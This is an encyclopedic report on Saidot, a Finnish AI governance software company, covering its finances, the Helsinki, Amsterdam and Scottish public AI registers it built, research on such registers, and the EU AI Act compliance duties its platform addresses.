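# Saidot: the Finnish company behind the Helsinki and Amsterdam AI registers

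## The company, its funding and its customers

Saidot is a Finnish software company that helps organisations keep track of the artificial intelligence they use. Its product is an AI governance platform, a web service where customers record their AI systems, the risks those systems carry, their measures against those risks and the rules that apply. Meeri Haataja founded the company in 2018 and is its chief executive. Saidot is registered in Espoo, next to Helsinki. It built the public AI registers that Helsinki and Amsterdam opened in September 2020, and it now sells software for managing AI risks and complying with the European Union's 2024 AI Act.

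A town might use a program that decides from residents' photographs which potholes to repair first. The town's *AI inventory* is its internal list of all such programs, recording who supplied each one, which department is responsible for it and what data it takes in. An *AI register* is the public counterpart, a searchable website where residents can look up the pothole program, read how it ranks the reports and find out whom to ask about it. The *AI governance platform* is the software behind both. An official might use it to note that the program neglects streets where few people send photographs, add a control (a measure that reduces a risk, here a monthly inspection of those streets) and choose which parts of the entry to publish.

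According to MyHelsinki, the city of Helsinki's promotional website, businesses could use an early version of Saidot's product to document their AI applications and manage the risks. They could also open an application to evaluation by customers and employees, and in future by the authorities. The software was still in beta at the time, and the EU was still preparing its AI law.

### Founding

Haataja took a master's degree at the Helsinki School of Economics and started out as a data scientist in telecommunications, according to NordTalks' short profile *Meeri Haataja*. She then joined the consultancy Accenture Analytics, where she worked on data strategies and large AI programmes for media, telecommunications, technology and retail companies. Her last post before Saidot was at OP Financial Group, Finland's largest financial services company, where she led its AI strategy and its work to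 comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

That combination is relevant to what Saidot sells. The GDPR requires most organisations of any size to keep a record of how they process personal data, and an AI inventory applies much the same idea to AI systems. The GDPR record may have given Haataja the idea for the inventory, but that is a guess.

It is unclear who founded the company with Haataja. NordTalks and MyHelsinki both call her a co-founder, and MyHelsinki mentions "founders" with experience in AI development and data protection, but neither names another founder. Press reports from 2023 call her simply the founder. They describe Veera Siivonen, the obvious candidate for co-founder, as a partner. Siivonen came from digital work in the health and media industries and has served as Saidot's chief commercial officer and as chair of its board.

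### Funding and accounts

Saidot's only publicly known investment round raised €1.75 million in October 2023. According to the news site EU-Startups, the Finnish investment firm Ventic and Crowberry Capital, a venture capital firm based in Iceland and Denmark, together invested €1.5 million. Business Finland, the state's innovation funding agency, added the other €250,000 after selecting Saidot for its Young Innovative Companies programme. Saidot planned to use the money to sell its platform in Europe and build new tools to help customers evaluate generative AI systems and make them safe.

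Saidot's *Tilinpäätös* (2024), the annual accounts for 2023 filed with the Finnish trade register, records €1.6 million in new equity for the year, €100,000 more than the two investors' reported sum. A capital loan of exactly €100,000 disappeared from the balance sheet in the same year. The most likely explanation is that the lender took shares instead of repayment, though this is not explicit in the accounts.

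Saidot's *Tilinpäätös* (2025), the accounts for 2024, completes a run of three years:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €461,476 | €254,279 | €338,473 |
| Grants | €83,621 | €227,357 | €297,300 |
| Staff costs | €230,495 | €299,883 | €734,381 |
| Loss for the year | €14,561 | €260,451 | €988,402 |
| Cash at year end | €301,925 | €1,345,532 | €336,064 |

Saidot is a very small business. Its revenue in 2024 was a third higher than in 2023 but well below that of 2022, and it received almost as much from grants as from customers. It spent the seed money largely on staff. The average headcount doubled from six to twelve, and staff costs more than doubled.

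The loss of €988,402 understates what Saidot spent. In 2024 it recorded €573,566 of product development as an asset, to be written off over several years, and deducted only €282,622 of such write-offs from that year's result. This is ordinary practice for a software company, but it makes the change in cash a better guide to spending than the loss. Cash fell by just over €1 million in 2024, although Saidot's borrowing from financial institutions rose by about €125,000. At that pace, the remaining €336,064 would have lasted about four months.

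The auditor nevertheless passed the accounts in June 2025 without flagging serious doubt about the company's survival, so new income, new funding or lower spending must have been expected. It is not known which. Saidot raised no new equity during 2024, and Tech.eu's *Saidot*, a funding database entry, lists no round after October 2023. The entry marks the company as "overdue" for one compared with similar start-ups. Further private investment from the existing owners might not appear in such a database.

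### The Scottish AI Register

The customer with the fullest public record is the Scottish Government. In 2021 it published a challenge through CivTech, a programme in its Digital Directorate that invites any company, team or individual to propose solutions to public-sector problems. CivTech pays shortlisted applicants to develop their ideas in an exploration stage. The best go on to an accelerator, where they work intensively to build the product and a business around it.

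The Scottish Government used the question as the title of its award notice, *How do we give the citizens of Scotland trust and agency* (2022). It wanted a way to hold "a meaningful dialogue with the public" about the use of AI in decisions, starting with parents and carers and decisions about their children. It budgeted £250,000 before tax. On 10 March 2022 it agreed a contract with Saidot worth £199,551.67.

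The number of firms that competed for the contract is uncertain. The usual figure of nine tenders comes from the Scottish Government's first notice, of 10 May 2022, which lists five of the bidders as small or medium-sized firms and all nine as based in EU countries. A second notice for the same contract, published on 1 August 2022, gives the same date and price but lists eleven tenders, six of them from smaller firms and all from outside the EU. It also lists Saidot as a United States company that is not a small business, directly beneath its address in Espoo. These obvious errors make the second count too unreliable to replace the first, and the safest reading is that about ten firms applied.

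The contract was worth roughly €240,000 at the exchange rate of the time, equal to about half of Saidot's revenue for 2022. Some of that sum may have been counted in 2023, because Saidot spreads the income from long projects over their duration. The company also does not break down its sales by customer. Still, its revenue fell after 2022, as one would expect if a single project had brought in much of that year's revenue.

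The product was the Scottish AI Register, which opened in March 2023. According to the Scottish AI Alliance's *Programme 8*, each entry covers the data a system uses, how the system works, who is accountable for it, its impact assessment, risk management and human oversight. (The Alliance is a partnership between the Scottish Government and The Data Lab, an innovation centre at the University of Edinburgh.) An entry is meant to follow a system from first idea to retirement. Members of the public can read a general description or the technical detail, and can send questions and comments about a particular system. Public bodies work in a back end that takes them through the same headings, with guidance for each.

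The register opened with two entries, and neither was for a system in routine use. One came from the Scottish Children's Reporter Administration, which decides whether a child's case should go to a children's hearing. It was exploring whether AI could schedule hearings, answer questions from participants or, most sensitively, support the decisions themselves. The other was Connecting You Now, a project to give disabled people better access to public services.

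The only first-hand account of the effect of filling in an entry also came from Connecting You Now. Its product manager, Jora Gill, is quoted in the Scottish AI Alliance's *Scottish AI Register Launches*, a post by the government's chief data officer. Gill said the risk section made the team "reflect deeply on potential data bias" and check its work against official equality guidance, and added that the listing would help the project demonstrate trust in its product. That commercial benefit is a reason to treat the praise with some care, but the account of the risk section's effect is specific and plausible.

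Registration was voluntary at first. Holyrood's *All public sector use of artificial intelligence to be registered* (2024) reported on 28 March that the government would make it compulsory, first for its own departments and then in phases across the public sector. Officials have since written as if the change were complete. Scottish Government's *Public Sector organisations use of digital services* (2025), an answer to a freedom of information request, refers to a register that "requires Public Sector organisations to register their use of AI". Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2026), an answer of December 2025 published the following May, is slightly more qualified. It says that ministers "have mandated use of the Register" and that work to expand its use across Scotland continues. Scottish Government's *Record your AI system*,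 the current instructions to public bodies, says they "must record relevant AI systems", including those they are only considering or testing.

Steel, writing from outside government in *Governing AI in the legislative gap*, a commentary on Scotland's new AI strategy, called the register "currently voluntary" and of little use as a full picture of AI in the public sector. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because ministers can instruct their own departments but not everyone else. In the Scottish Government's *Local Authority digital systems and use of artificial intelligence queries*, officials explained that they have no oversight of the software councils use and cannot unilaterally direct councils. Councils run Scotland's schools and social care, where many of the more consequential uses of AI are likely to arise. The mandate therefore applies to central government, but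 without a law behind it, it is closer to a strong request for local government.

Richard Lochhead, the minister for business, claimed in the Scottish AI Alliance's *SAIA 5 Year Report* (2026) that Scotland was the first country in the world to mandate an AI register for the public sector. The government's 2024 announcement had claimed only a first within the United Kingdom. Given the position of the councils, "for the public sector" also somewhat overstates the mandate's scope.

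The register's size is harder to establish than its legal standing. It had two entries in March 2023, and Futurescot's *Is Scotland ready for artificial intelligence*, an undated article published after the launch, also lists two. When a member of the public asked in 2025 for a list of the AI systems in use, officials pointed to the register and gave no number. They added that the government keeps no other central list, so it has no central record of any systems missing from the register.

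Saidot built the Scottish register, but the public record doesn't show whether it still supplies the software. In Open Government Partnership's *Create a Public AI Register for Scotland*, an undated set of commitments, the Scottish Government reported that it was running a procurement to renew the contract for the tool and was moving earlier entries "from the old to the new product", but it didn't name the supplier. The new product could be a later version of Saidot's platform or a competitor's. Two other details suggest, though not conclusively, that Saidot is no longer the supplier. In December 2025 officials said that, as part of running the register, the government was itself designing a governance tool to record AI risks centrally, which is one of the main purposes of Saidot's platform. Public bodies also now register a system by filling in a template and sending it to the government's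 AI policy team, which requires no specialised platform.

### Other customers

Beyond Scotland, the evidence for who uses Saidot is thin and mostly old.

| Customer | Who names it | When | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish Government | Its own contract notices | May and August 2022 | Public record; present status unclear |
| City of Helsinki | MyHelsinki | Undated, before the EU AI Act | The city's own website |
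| City of Amsterdam | NordTalks | Undated | A profile of Haataja, not a statement by the city |
| Deloitte | EU-Startups and Tech.eu | October 2023 | None from Deloitte |

The evidence that Helsinki and Amsterdam were customers is stronger than the table alone suggests, because both cities opened their registers to the public. However, opening a register in 2020 does not prove that either city had a subscription in 2026. MyHelsinki reported that Saidot had customers in Europe, North America and Asia, but named only Helsinki.

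Deloitte, the accounting and consulting group, is the only large private company on the list, and the claim that it is a customer comes from coverage of Saidot's seed round. EU-Startups and Tech.eu's *Finnish AI governance startup Saidot secures €1.75M for safe AI implementation* carried the same quotations and much of the same wording, which suggests that both drew on one press release. Neither outlet explained what Deloitte had bought, or whether the customer was the whole group or one of its national firms. Saidot's total revenue in 2023 was €254,279, so it cannot have been selling much to Deloitte.

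## The Helsinki and Amsterdam registers

Helsinki and Amsterdam launched their AI registers on 28 September 2020, during an online summit on internet policy. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) described them as probably the first in the world. According to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*, Saidot developed both. City departments decided which of their systems to list, and each entry gave contact details for the official responsible.

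The three partners also produced a white paper, *Public AI Registers*, to help other governments do the same. Amsterdam Smart City, a local innovation platform, credited it to Meeri Haataja, Linda van de Fliert and Pasi Rautio, who worked for Saidot, Amsterdam and Helsinki respectively. The paper also served as advertising for Saidot, since it urged every government organisation to publish the kind of record that Saidot's software produced.

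Helsinki's first list included only a system for managing the city library's collection and four chatbots, which recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking. Amsterdam's included only an automated parking control system, a tool for sorting residents' reports of problems in public space, and an algorithm that estimated whether a home was an illegal holiday rental. Johnson reported in *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency to public deployments* that both registers were beta versions. An Amsterdam official promised that the city would add all its algorithms to its register after collecting feedback.

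Haataja explained in The Batch's *Transparency for Smart Cities* that government agencies were taking part voluntarily "for now". The definitions were broad enough for longer lists, since a large city almost certainly has more than five systems that meet them. Amsterdam counted any software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to make predictions, make decisions or give advice. Helsinki included even simple programs that the public might regard as AI but experts might not.

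### What an entry contains

Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio wanted a register to document the decisions and assumptions behind an algorithm from its development to its retirement. They proposed that officials describe every system under eight headings, with help from their suppliers. The entry for *Parking chatbot*, one of the City of Helsinki's first chatbots, follows this scheme closely.

| Heading | What residents can read | What they cannot find |
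|---|---|---|
| Purpose and impacts | The chatbot answers questions on the city's parking website; the city also uses it to try out the technology | How many people use it |
| Accountability | The Urban Environment Division, a named contact, a phone number and the supplier, IBM | What the city pays IBM |
| Datasets | Sample questions from city staff; map data on meters, payment zones and resident parking; conversation logs, which the city deletes six months after analysing them | The sample questions themselves |
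| Data processing | IBM's Watson Assistant identifies the topic of a question and follows a scripted path; users can switch to a member of staff | The share of questions it answers correctly |
| Non-discrimination | It works in Finnish, Swedish and English but cannot correct spelling mistakes, which may hinder non-native speakers | Results for each language |
| Human oversight | Staff review the logs, users' feedback and the questions the chatbot could not answer | How often they do so |
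| Risks and mitigation | Users may type in personal data; wrong advice may lead to a parking charge; attackers may overload the service | How often any of this has happened |
| Explainability | No separate heading | Why the chatbot gave a particular answer |

Most usefully, the entry explains that the city accepts claims from drivers charged for parking in the wrong place because of the chatbot, and how to submit one. It does not show how reliable the chatbot is, because the city measures the share of correct answers but does not publish it. The entry is also undated, so readers cannot tell whether the description is still accurate.

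Much of the text is also boilerplate. Several sections of the City of Helsinki's *Helsinki chatbot*, the entry for an outdoor recreation assistant called Urho, match the parking entry almost word for word, but the Urho entry leaves out the risk of wrong advice. Some copying is reasonable because both chatbots run on the same IBM product, but it weakens the idea that completing an entry makes a department think anew about each system.

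Amsterdam's holiday-rental algorithm was more consequential because a high score could lead to an earlier inspection of someone's home. According to its current entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, residents may let their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time. When a neighbour or a rental platform reported a suspected breach, the algorithm estimated the probability that the rental was illegal. Staff used the estimate to decide which reports to investigate first, and an inspector then established the facts.

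The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used five years of past cases, along with data such as the occupants' names and dates of birth, the size and type of the home, and whether the report was anonymous. A second method, SHAP, showed staff which facts raised or lowered each estimate. The city admits in the entry that the algorithm had "a substantial influence" on the order of investigations.

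A resident still cannot find out how often the estimates were right, or whether the city checked if they were less accurate for some groups than for others. This entry uses the Dutch government's national form and has no equivalent of the white paper's heading on non-discrimination. Amsterdam left the field for impact assessments blank but linked to a related document. The status is "Out of use", with no reason or end date.

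The start date, July 2022, is more favourable to the city. The algorithm had first appeared in the register almost two years earlier, so Amsterdam seems to have published the description while it was still testing the system. Residents could therefore have objected before the system went into regular use.

### The dispute over their value

Less than a month after the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the registers in an editorial letter called *AI as a Public Service*. He thought that talk of superintelligence and killer robots distracted people from the real uses of AI, and he valued the registers for treating AI as an ordinary public utility. He argued that officials would make better decisions about AI simply because "someone may be watching". He was not concerned that the registers listed few services, since the cities could easily add more, and he thought the strategy was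 worth pursuing even if these two registers failed.

Cath and Jansen, who had both done fieldwork on the politics of technology in the Netherlands, called this praise premature in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). They counted five entries in Helsinki's register and three in Amsterdam's, nearly all for uncontroversial services. Amsterdam had also removed two entries from its list between January and August 2021. One was for a camera system that monitored whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. Its page remained online, but the homepage no longer linked to it, and Cath and Jansen could find no explanation.

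Cath and Jansen were more concerned about what the registers left out than about the numbers. Neither register covered policing or welfare, the fields in which algorithms had done the most damage in the Netherlands. Campaigners had recently won a court case against a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, whose workings the state had kept largely secret. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying partly on automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Cath and Jansen warned that a voluntary list of harmless chatbots could become "ethics theater", a visible safeguard that protects nobody. They also objected that cities register AI only after deciding to use it, so registration avoids the question of whether they should.

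Amsterdam could not have addressed some of these complaints in its register. It could not make the police disclose their facial recognition trials, or make private companies describe the scanning cars they drove through the city. But Dutch municipalities administer social assistance themselves, so leaving welfare out of the register was the city's own choice.

Neither the cities nor Haataja seem to have answered the commentary directly. Cath and Jansen reported that Amsterdam's staff were aware of the register's limits and honest about them. The city's fullest defence came years later, in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). Lisette Kalshoven, who leads the city's digital rights team, argued that "secrecy breeds distrust", that people cannot challenge a decision if they don't know how an algorithm contributed to it, and that openness pushes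 an organisation to stay critical of its own systems. Amsterdam had developed separate checks for privacy, bias and legality in 2020, and both the city and the Dutch interior ministry accepted that publication alone is not enough. This concedes much of the critics' case, but whether publishing a list changes how officials behave remains in dispute.

### Research on whether registers work

The most direct evidence is from the Netherlands. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, interviewed 27 people and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public bodies that publish registers, and others for regulators and campaign groups that might use them. She found that public bodies did disclose selectively, as Cath and Jansen had argued, and that the regulators and campaigners did not find the registers useful. She also found a possible "disciplining effect" on the public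 bodies, and concluded that registers were "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) gives more detail from her study. More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Registration had a disciplining effect because organisations had to explain why a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. The Scottish product manager who praised the risk section of Saidot's later register described much the same experience.

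This partly vindicates Floridi, who relied more on the possibility that people would read the registers than on their actually doing so. But the evidence is fairly weak. Interviews can show that officials believe registration made them more careful, but not that their algorithms became fairer or that they abandoned any bad ones. An effect that depends on possible readers might also fade once officials realise that few people are reading.

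Peljto and colleagues audited two German platforms. They made a checklist from a proposal for a national register and compared it with the information publicly available on each site. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten covers public administration and described 115 active systems in May 2026. The Plattform Lernende Systeme lists 1,305 AI projects, many of them in research and industry. Both did reasonably well on basic descriptions but badly on risk. The Marktplatz had fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed. The Plattform published nothing on risk.

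The checklist has weaknesses. It gives a missing logo the same weight as a missing assessment of fundamental rights, and the second platform was never meant to hold government to account. Still, the empty fields closely resemble those in Amsterdam's holiday-rental entry, and the German public-sector platform is also voluntary.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from 72 countries using 23 common fields. It excluded city registers but included the Dutch national one. Every source named the system and the organisation responsible. Only the Dutch and American registers had a field for risks, and only the American one had a field for how people could appeal. By that standard, the 2020 white paper was ahead of most governments, and Helsinki's parking entry, which includes a route for claims,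 is better than the typical national record.

Das and Guha also found that longer forms did not guarantee fuller disclosure. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies completed only 55% of them on average. Argentina had five fields and completed them all. They then checked the Dutch register against a separate European catalogue of public-sector technology and could match only nine of the catalogue's 168 Dutch records. The true overlap is probably larger, because differences in naming may have hidden some matches. Even so, a register can't be assumed to list all the AI a government uses.

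A study of Canada's first federal AI register supports the critics' broader point that choosing what to list is political. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 systems in the register, which opened in November 2025. They argued that such registers help determine what the public can hold officials accountable for, rather than neutrally describing government activity.

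### Amsterdam's move to the national register

Amsterdam no longer has its own register. The Dutch House of Representatives had called for a national one, which opened in December 2022 and drew on Amsterdam's experience. The city merged its register into the national one on 1 January 2025. Digital Government said the reasons were greater efficiency and lower management costs for the city. Saidot had supplied the original software for Amsterdam's register, but it is not clear whether the company was still involved by the time of the merger.

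The national register had more than 1,300 algorithms from over 500 organisations by April 2026. Amsterdam accounted for 61 of them, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam*, compared with three in 2021. Cath and Jansen had thought that the most sensitive systems were unlikely ever to appear. For the city's own systems, that prediction was largely wrong. The list includes:

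- Smart Check, a tool that helped staff decide which applications for living support to investigate
- an application form that can award a benefit automatically
- a system that compares faces to catch people registering under someone else's identity
- dashboards on demonstrations and on orders banning people from an area

Eleven of the 61 systems are out of use but remain on the list, an improvement on 2021, when systems were removed without explanation. Staff last changed 58 of the entries between 9 and 17 September 2025, which suggests a single review of the whole list.

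The quality of disclosure has improved less than the quantity. The impact assessment field is blank in 33 entries. Many of those describe low-risk tools, such as software for modelling groundwater, but 11 are in the register's category of "impactful algorithms", including the face comparison system. Only three entries (5%) list IAMA, the Dutch government's human rights assessment for algorithms. Nieuwenhuizen found the same share nationally. The city classes its dashboards on demonstrations and area bans as "other algorithms", a lower category, and gives no assessment for either. The interior ministry has asked the government's audit service to examine how consistently organisations complete their entries.

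### Helsinki's register today

Helsinki kept its own site, which has grown slowly. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* had nine entries, up from five at launch. Eight are chatbots, and the ninth is the library system from 2020. One of the chatbots, Urho, is no longer in use. None of the descriptions mentions generative AI, whereas Amsterdam lists several generative AI tools, including an assistant for its staff.

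According to the City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*, the register covers all the AI systems the city uses, and staff update it constantly. Both claims are doubtful. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, quoted Rautio on how hard it is to decide what belongs in the register of a city with almost 40,000 employees. Eight working systems would be very few for an organisation of that size, particularly under Helsinki's broad definition of AI.

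The date of the latest update is unknown because the entries are undated. Helsinki has clearly added systems since 2021, including chatbots for summer job vouchers and rental housing. The only dated page is the city's *English Accessibility Notice*, which staff wrote in September 2020 and promised to revise whenever the site changed.

It is also unclear whether Saidot still runs the software. The notice names the City Executive Office as the site's administrator and does not mention Saidot. But the notice dates from the launch, when Saidot was publicly known to be involved, so the omission is little evidence that the company has since stopped running it.

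Saidot continued to work with the city after the launch. In summer 2021 it was a subcontractor to Helsinki's Education Division, which was developing AIHOKS, a tool for vocational schools. The *AI Policy Research Clinic Policy Paper* (2021) describes how such tools could send students automatic notifications, identify those at risk of falling behind and give teachers more information about their progress. It also warns that using predictions in decisions about individuals carries serious ethical and legal obligations.

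The paper came out of a three-week clinic at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The center's project page, *AI*, describes a dozen early-career scholars from around the world who met their Helsinki partners online. One group wrote *The playbook on participation and accountability in city challenges* (Drobotowicz, Vidal and colleagues, 2021), a guide to involving the people affected by a tool while it is still being designed. It sets out a four-phase process and separates essential steps from recommended ones.

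The playbook partly addressed Cath and Jansen's objection that registers come too late, because it would have given students and teachers a say before the city deployed anything. It is unknown whether Helsinki followed the advice. AIHOKS is not among the register's nine entries, so either the city never put it into use or the register is incomplete.

### A shared format for European cities

The registers have most clearly influenced other cities. In January 2023 Eurocities, a network of large European cities, published the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, a common list of the information a city's register should contain. Wray (2023), in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms*, reported that the standard built on the work of Amsterdam and Helsinki. Barcelona, Bologna, Brussels, Eindhoven, Mannheim, Rotterdam and Sofia joined them in the project. The standard is free and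 open source, so a city can adopt it without buying anything from Saidot.

In some respects it is more detailed than the Dutch national form. Peljto and colleagues found that it separates training data from the data the system processes in daily use, which the Dutch form does not. It also has a field for how people can object to a decision, and an optional one for bias in the data. A city can record a system at any of seven stages, from planned to retired, so it can tell residents about the system before it goes live. But participation is voluntary, and because every field takes free text, a city can fill even a required one with a single vague sentence.

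## The compliance platform and the EU AI Act

Saidot's product was at first partly for the public, but gradually became one mostly for the people inside an organisation who are responsible for its AI. An early profile of Haataja by the Berkman Klein Center describes Saidot as developing "a platform for systematic AI governance, transparency and communication", so internal governance was part of the plan from the start. After the city registers opened, NordTalks still described the product as a tool for teams that wanted to make their AI transparent and discuss it with stakeholders. The Scottish register of March 2023 had both a public site and a back end for officials.

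Saidot's emphasis had changed by November 2024, when its press release announcing a link with Microsoft's cloud service covered models, risks and compliance but did not mention public registers. Saidot's current descriptions still include a "transparency report", but mainly as a document customers export for an audit.

The AI Act probably explains much of this. Public registers were voluntary and only governments wanted them, whereas the Act, in force since August 2024, creates duties for companies in every industry.

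### What the Act requires

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to its use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For many other systems, including most chatbots, the only duty is to disclose that they are AI.

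A provider can argue that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and still register the system. This exemption is never available for a system that profiles people.

The duties depend on an organisation's role. In Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act*, the law firm defines a provider as a party that develops an AI system and supplies it on the EU market, and a deployer as one that uses AI in its business. For high-risk systems, their main duties are these:

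| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and instructions, complete a conformity assessment | Appoint competent people to oversee the system; an employer must also inform its workers |
| During use | Monitor performance, correct faults, report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, inform the people it helps to make decisions about |
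| EU database | Register itself and its Annex III systems | Register its use, if it is a public authority |

The EU database is the closest thing in the Act to the registers Saidot built for Helsinki and Amsterdam. Under Article 49, public authorities, EU institutions and anyone acting on their behalf must register before they use a high-risk system from Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems, which providers register nationally. Entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section. Private companies do not have to register their use.

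The database will therefore leave out much of what a city register contains. Helsinki's chatbots, for example, would probably not qualify as high-risk. The database will also keep the public from seeing police systems, whose absence from the city registers was one of Cath and Jansen's main complaints.

### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, only nine days before the old deadline. It sets two new dates:

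- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the Annex III areas, such as recruitment tools
- **2 August 2028** for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices

Lawmakers said the delay was because both the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. The article on registration was not postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system were, so public bodies probably have nothing to register before December 2027.

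A less noticed clause may matter more to Saidot. If a type of high-risk system is on the market before its deadline, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A private employer could buy an existing recruitment tool in 2028 and never come under the high-risk rules if the design stayed the same. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes.

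The European Union also shortened the registration form for systems that providers consider exempt. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons in the database, though national authorities can still request the full assessment.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Organisations have had duties on staff training in AI since February 2025, although the Omnibus softened them. Rules on disclosing chatbots and deepfakes took effect in August 2026, and a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images followed on 2 December 2026.

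Compliance vendors like to cite the Act's largest fine, which White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) puts at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. That maximum applies to banned practices. The maximum for breaching the duties for high-risk systems is €15 million or 3%.

### How the platform works

Almost everything known about the platform comes from Saidot's own descriptions in software directories. According to G2's *Saidot Reviews*, it consists of two connected products. Saidot Library is a reference collection of more than 260 AI risks, 620 controls and 110 policies, with risk analyses of over 100 AI models and products. In Saidot Governance, customers keep an inventory of their own systems and apply the library's material to them.

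A knowledge graph, a database that stores the links between items as well as the items themselves, connects the two. A company might have three programs built on the same language model. If the model tends to invent facts, an employee can record that risk once, on the model, and all three programs inherit it. Controls and risk levels pass along the same links, so if the model's risk level later rises, the change reaches every connected program.

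The design is reasonable, and others use it too. *Usage Governance Advisor* (2024), a research paper, describes a tool with a similar graph, which links an intended use to suitable models, the models to test results, and the results to measures against the risks. Saidot's rival Credo AI also advertises a knowledge graph, with over 160 policies, 110 controls and 16 categories of risk. These counts are a poor way to compare products, since one vendor's category may contain twenty of another's risks.

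GetApp, a software directory, listed three Saidot plans in November 2026. The smallest cost €1,000 a month and covered two AI systems. The library alone cost €1,400, and the enterprise plan, which included the library and up to 30 systems, cost €3,100. Saidot's 2024 revenue would equal about nine enterprise subscriptions at that price.

### An illustration: ranking job applicants

The following case is invented. A supermarket chain buys a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The supplier built it on a general-purpose language model. A recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview.

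The middle column below follows the functions that Saidot describes on G2 and GetApp.

| Step | What the platform can do | What the chain's staff must do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Store the program's purpose, supplier and owner; import details of models from connected services | Discover that recruiters are using it and find out which model it runs on |
| Classification | Propose a risk class, which users can change | Describe the actual use accurately and settle who is provider and who is deployer |
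| Risks | Copy known risks from the model and dataset; offer scales of 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact | Add the risks specific to hiring and choose the scores |
| Controls | Suggest measures from the library | Choose them, pay for them and carry them out |
| Evidence | Attach test results and documents to each control | Decide whether they show that the control works |
| Review | Send the entry to internal or external reviewers and keep a trail of changes | Approve, restrict or reject the program |
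| Report | Produce a transparency report from the record | Check that it is true and decide who should see it |

The program is clearly high-risk. Annex III explicitly covers AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and the supplier cannot claim the exemption because the program profiles people.

The chain's role depends on what it did with the software. Validaitor, another vendor of compliance software, explains that an employer who sets up an applicant-scoring service within the provider's instructions generally remains a deployer. But if the chain had bought a general document-analysis tool and turned it into a ranking system, it might have become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The product's name in an inventory would not show the difference, so someone has to know how the recruiters used it.

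Inheritance helps only partly with the risks. If the language model has a known tendency to reproduce social bias, the ranking program would inherit that risk automatically. The chain's recipe chatbot would inherit it too if it used the same model, although bias matters far more in hiring. The model's record also could not include risks specific to this use, such as the program marking down applicants who took several years off to raise children.

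Suppose the chain tests for this and finds that the program puts 30 of 200 male applicants (15%) and 18 of 200 female applicants (9%) in its top group. The platform can store those figures as evidence, but they don't show why the rates differ. The men may have had more relevant experience, or the program may be penalising career breaks. To find out, an analyst could submit pairs of applications identical except for a career break. If the break lowers the ranking, a manager then has to decide whether to stop using the program, since a score from 1 to 5 doesn't determine that decision.

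Inheritance might also have filled the gap in Helsinki's register, which listed the risk of wrong advice for only one of two chatbots built on the same IBM product, but it would have made even more of the register's text identical.

### Microsoft, Vivicta and AI agents

Since 2024 Saidot has tried to connect its records to the platforms where companies build and run AI. An integration it announced in November 2024 lets customers import models from Microsoft Azure into a new Model Catalogue, where they can assign each model an owner, add guidelines for its use and link it to risks, datasets and systems. This reduces the manual work of keeping an inventory of Azure models.

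In May 2025 Microsoft connected Azure AI Foundry, its service for building AI applications, to Saidot for testing AI systems. A team can generate an evaluation plan in Saidot based on a system's risks and run it in Foundry (Sameki, 2025, *How Azure AI Foundry and Partners Simplify Governance Without Slowing Developers Down*). Foundry matches the plan to the appropriate automatic tests, and the results go back to Saidot for the compliance staff to review.

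This is the most useful addition to the platform, because test results are much better evidence than a completed form. The tests still have to fit the risk. For example, a test for offensive language would not show how the supermarket's program treats career breaks.

Microsoft also made the connection available for Credo AI and its own compliance product, Purview Compliance Manager, so Saidot depends on a partner that competes with it.

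Saidot uses consultancies to sell and install its platform. Miltton (2025), which advises companies on communications and sustainability, announced a partnership in March 2025. A larger partnership followed on 24 February 2026 with Vivicta (2026), a Nordic IT services company with more than 7,000 experts. Vivicta helps customers set their principles and responsibilities for AI, registers and audits their systems, connects Saidot's platform to their other software, and can then run the whole arrangement for them. Working through partners is a sensible way for a company that had twelve employees in 2024 to reach large customers. Neither partner has reported how many customers have signed up.

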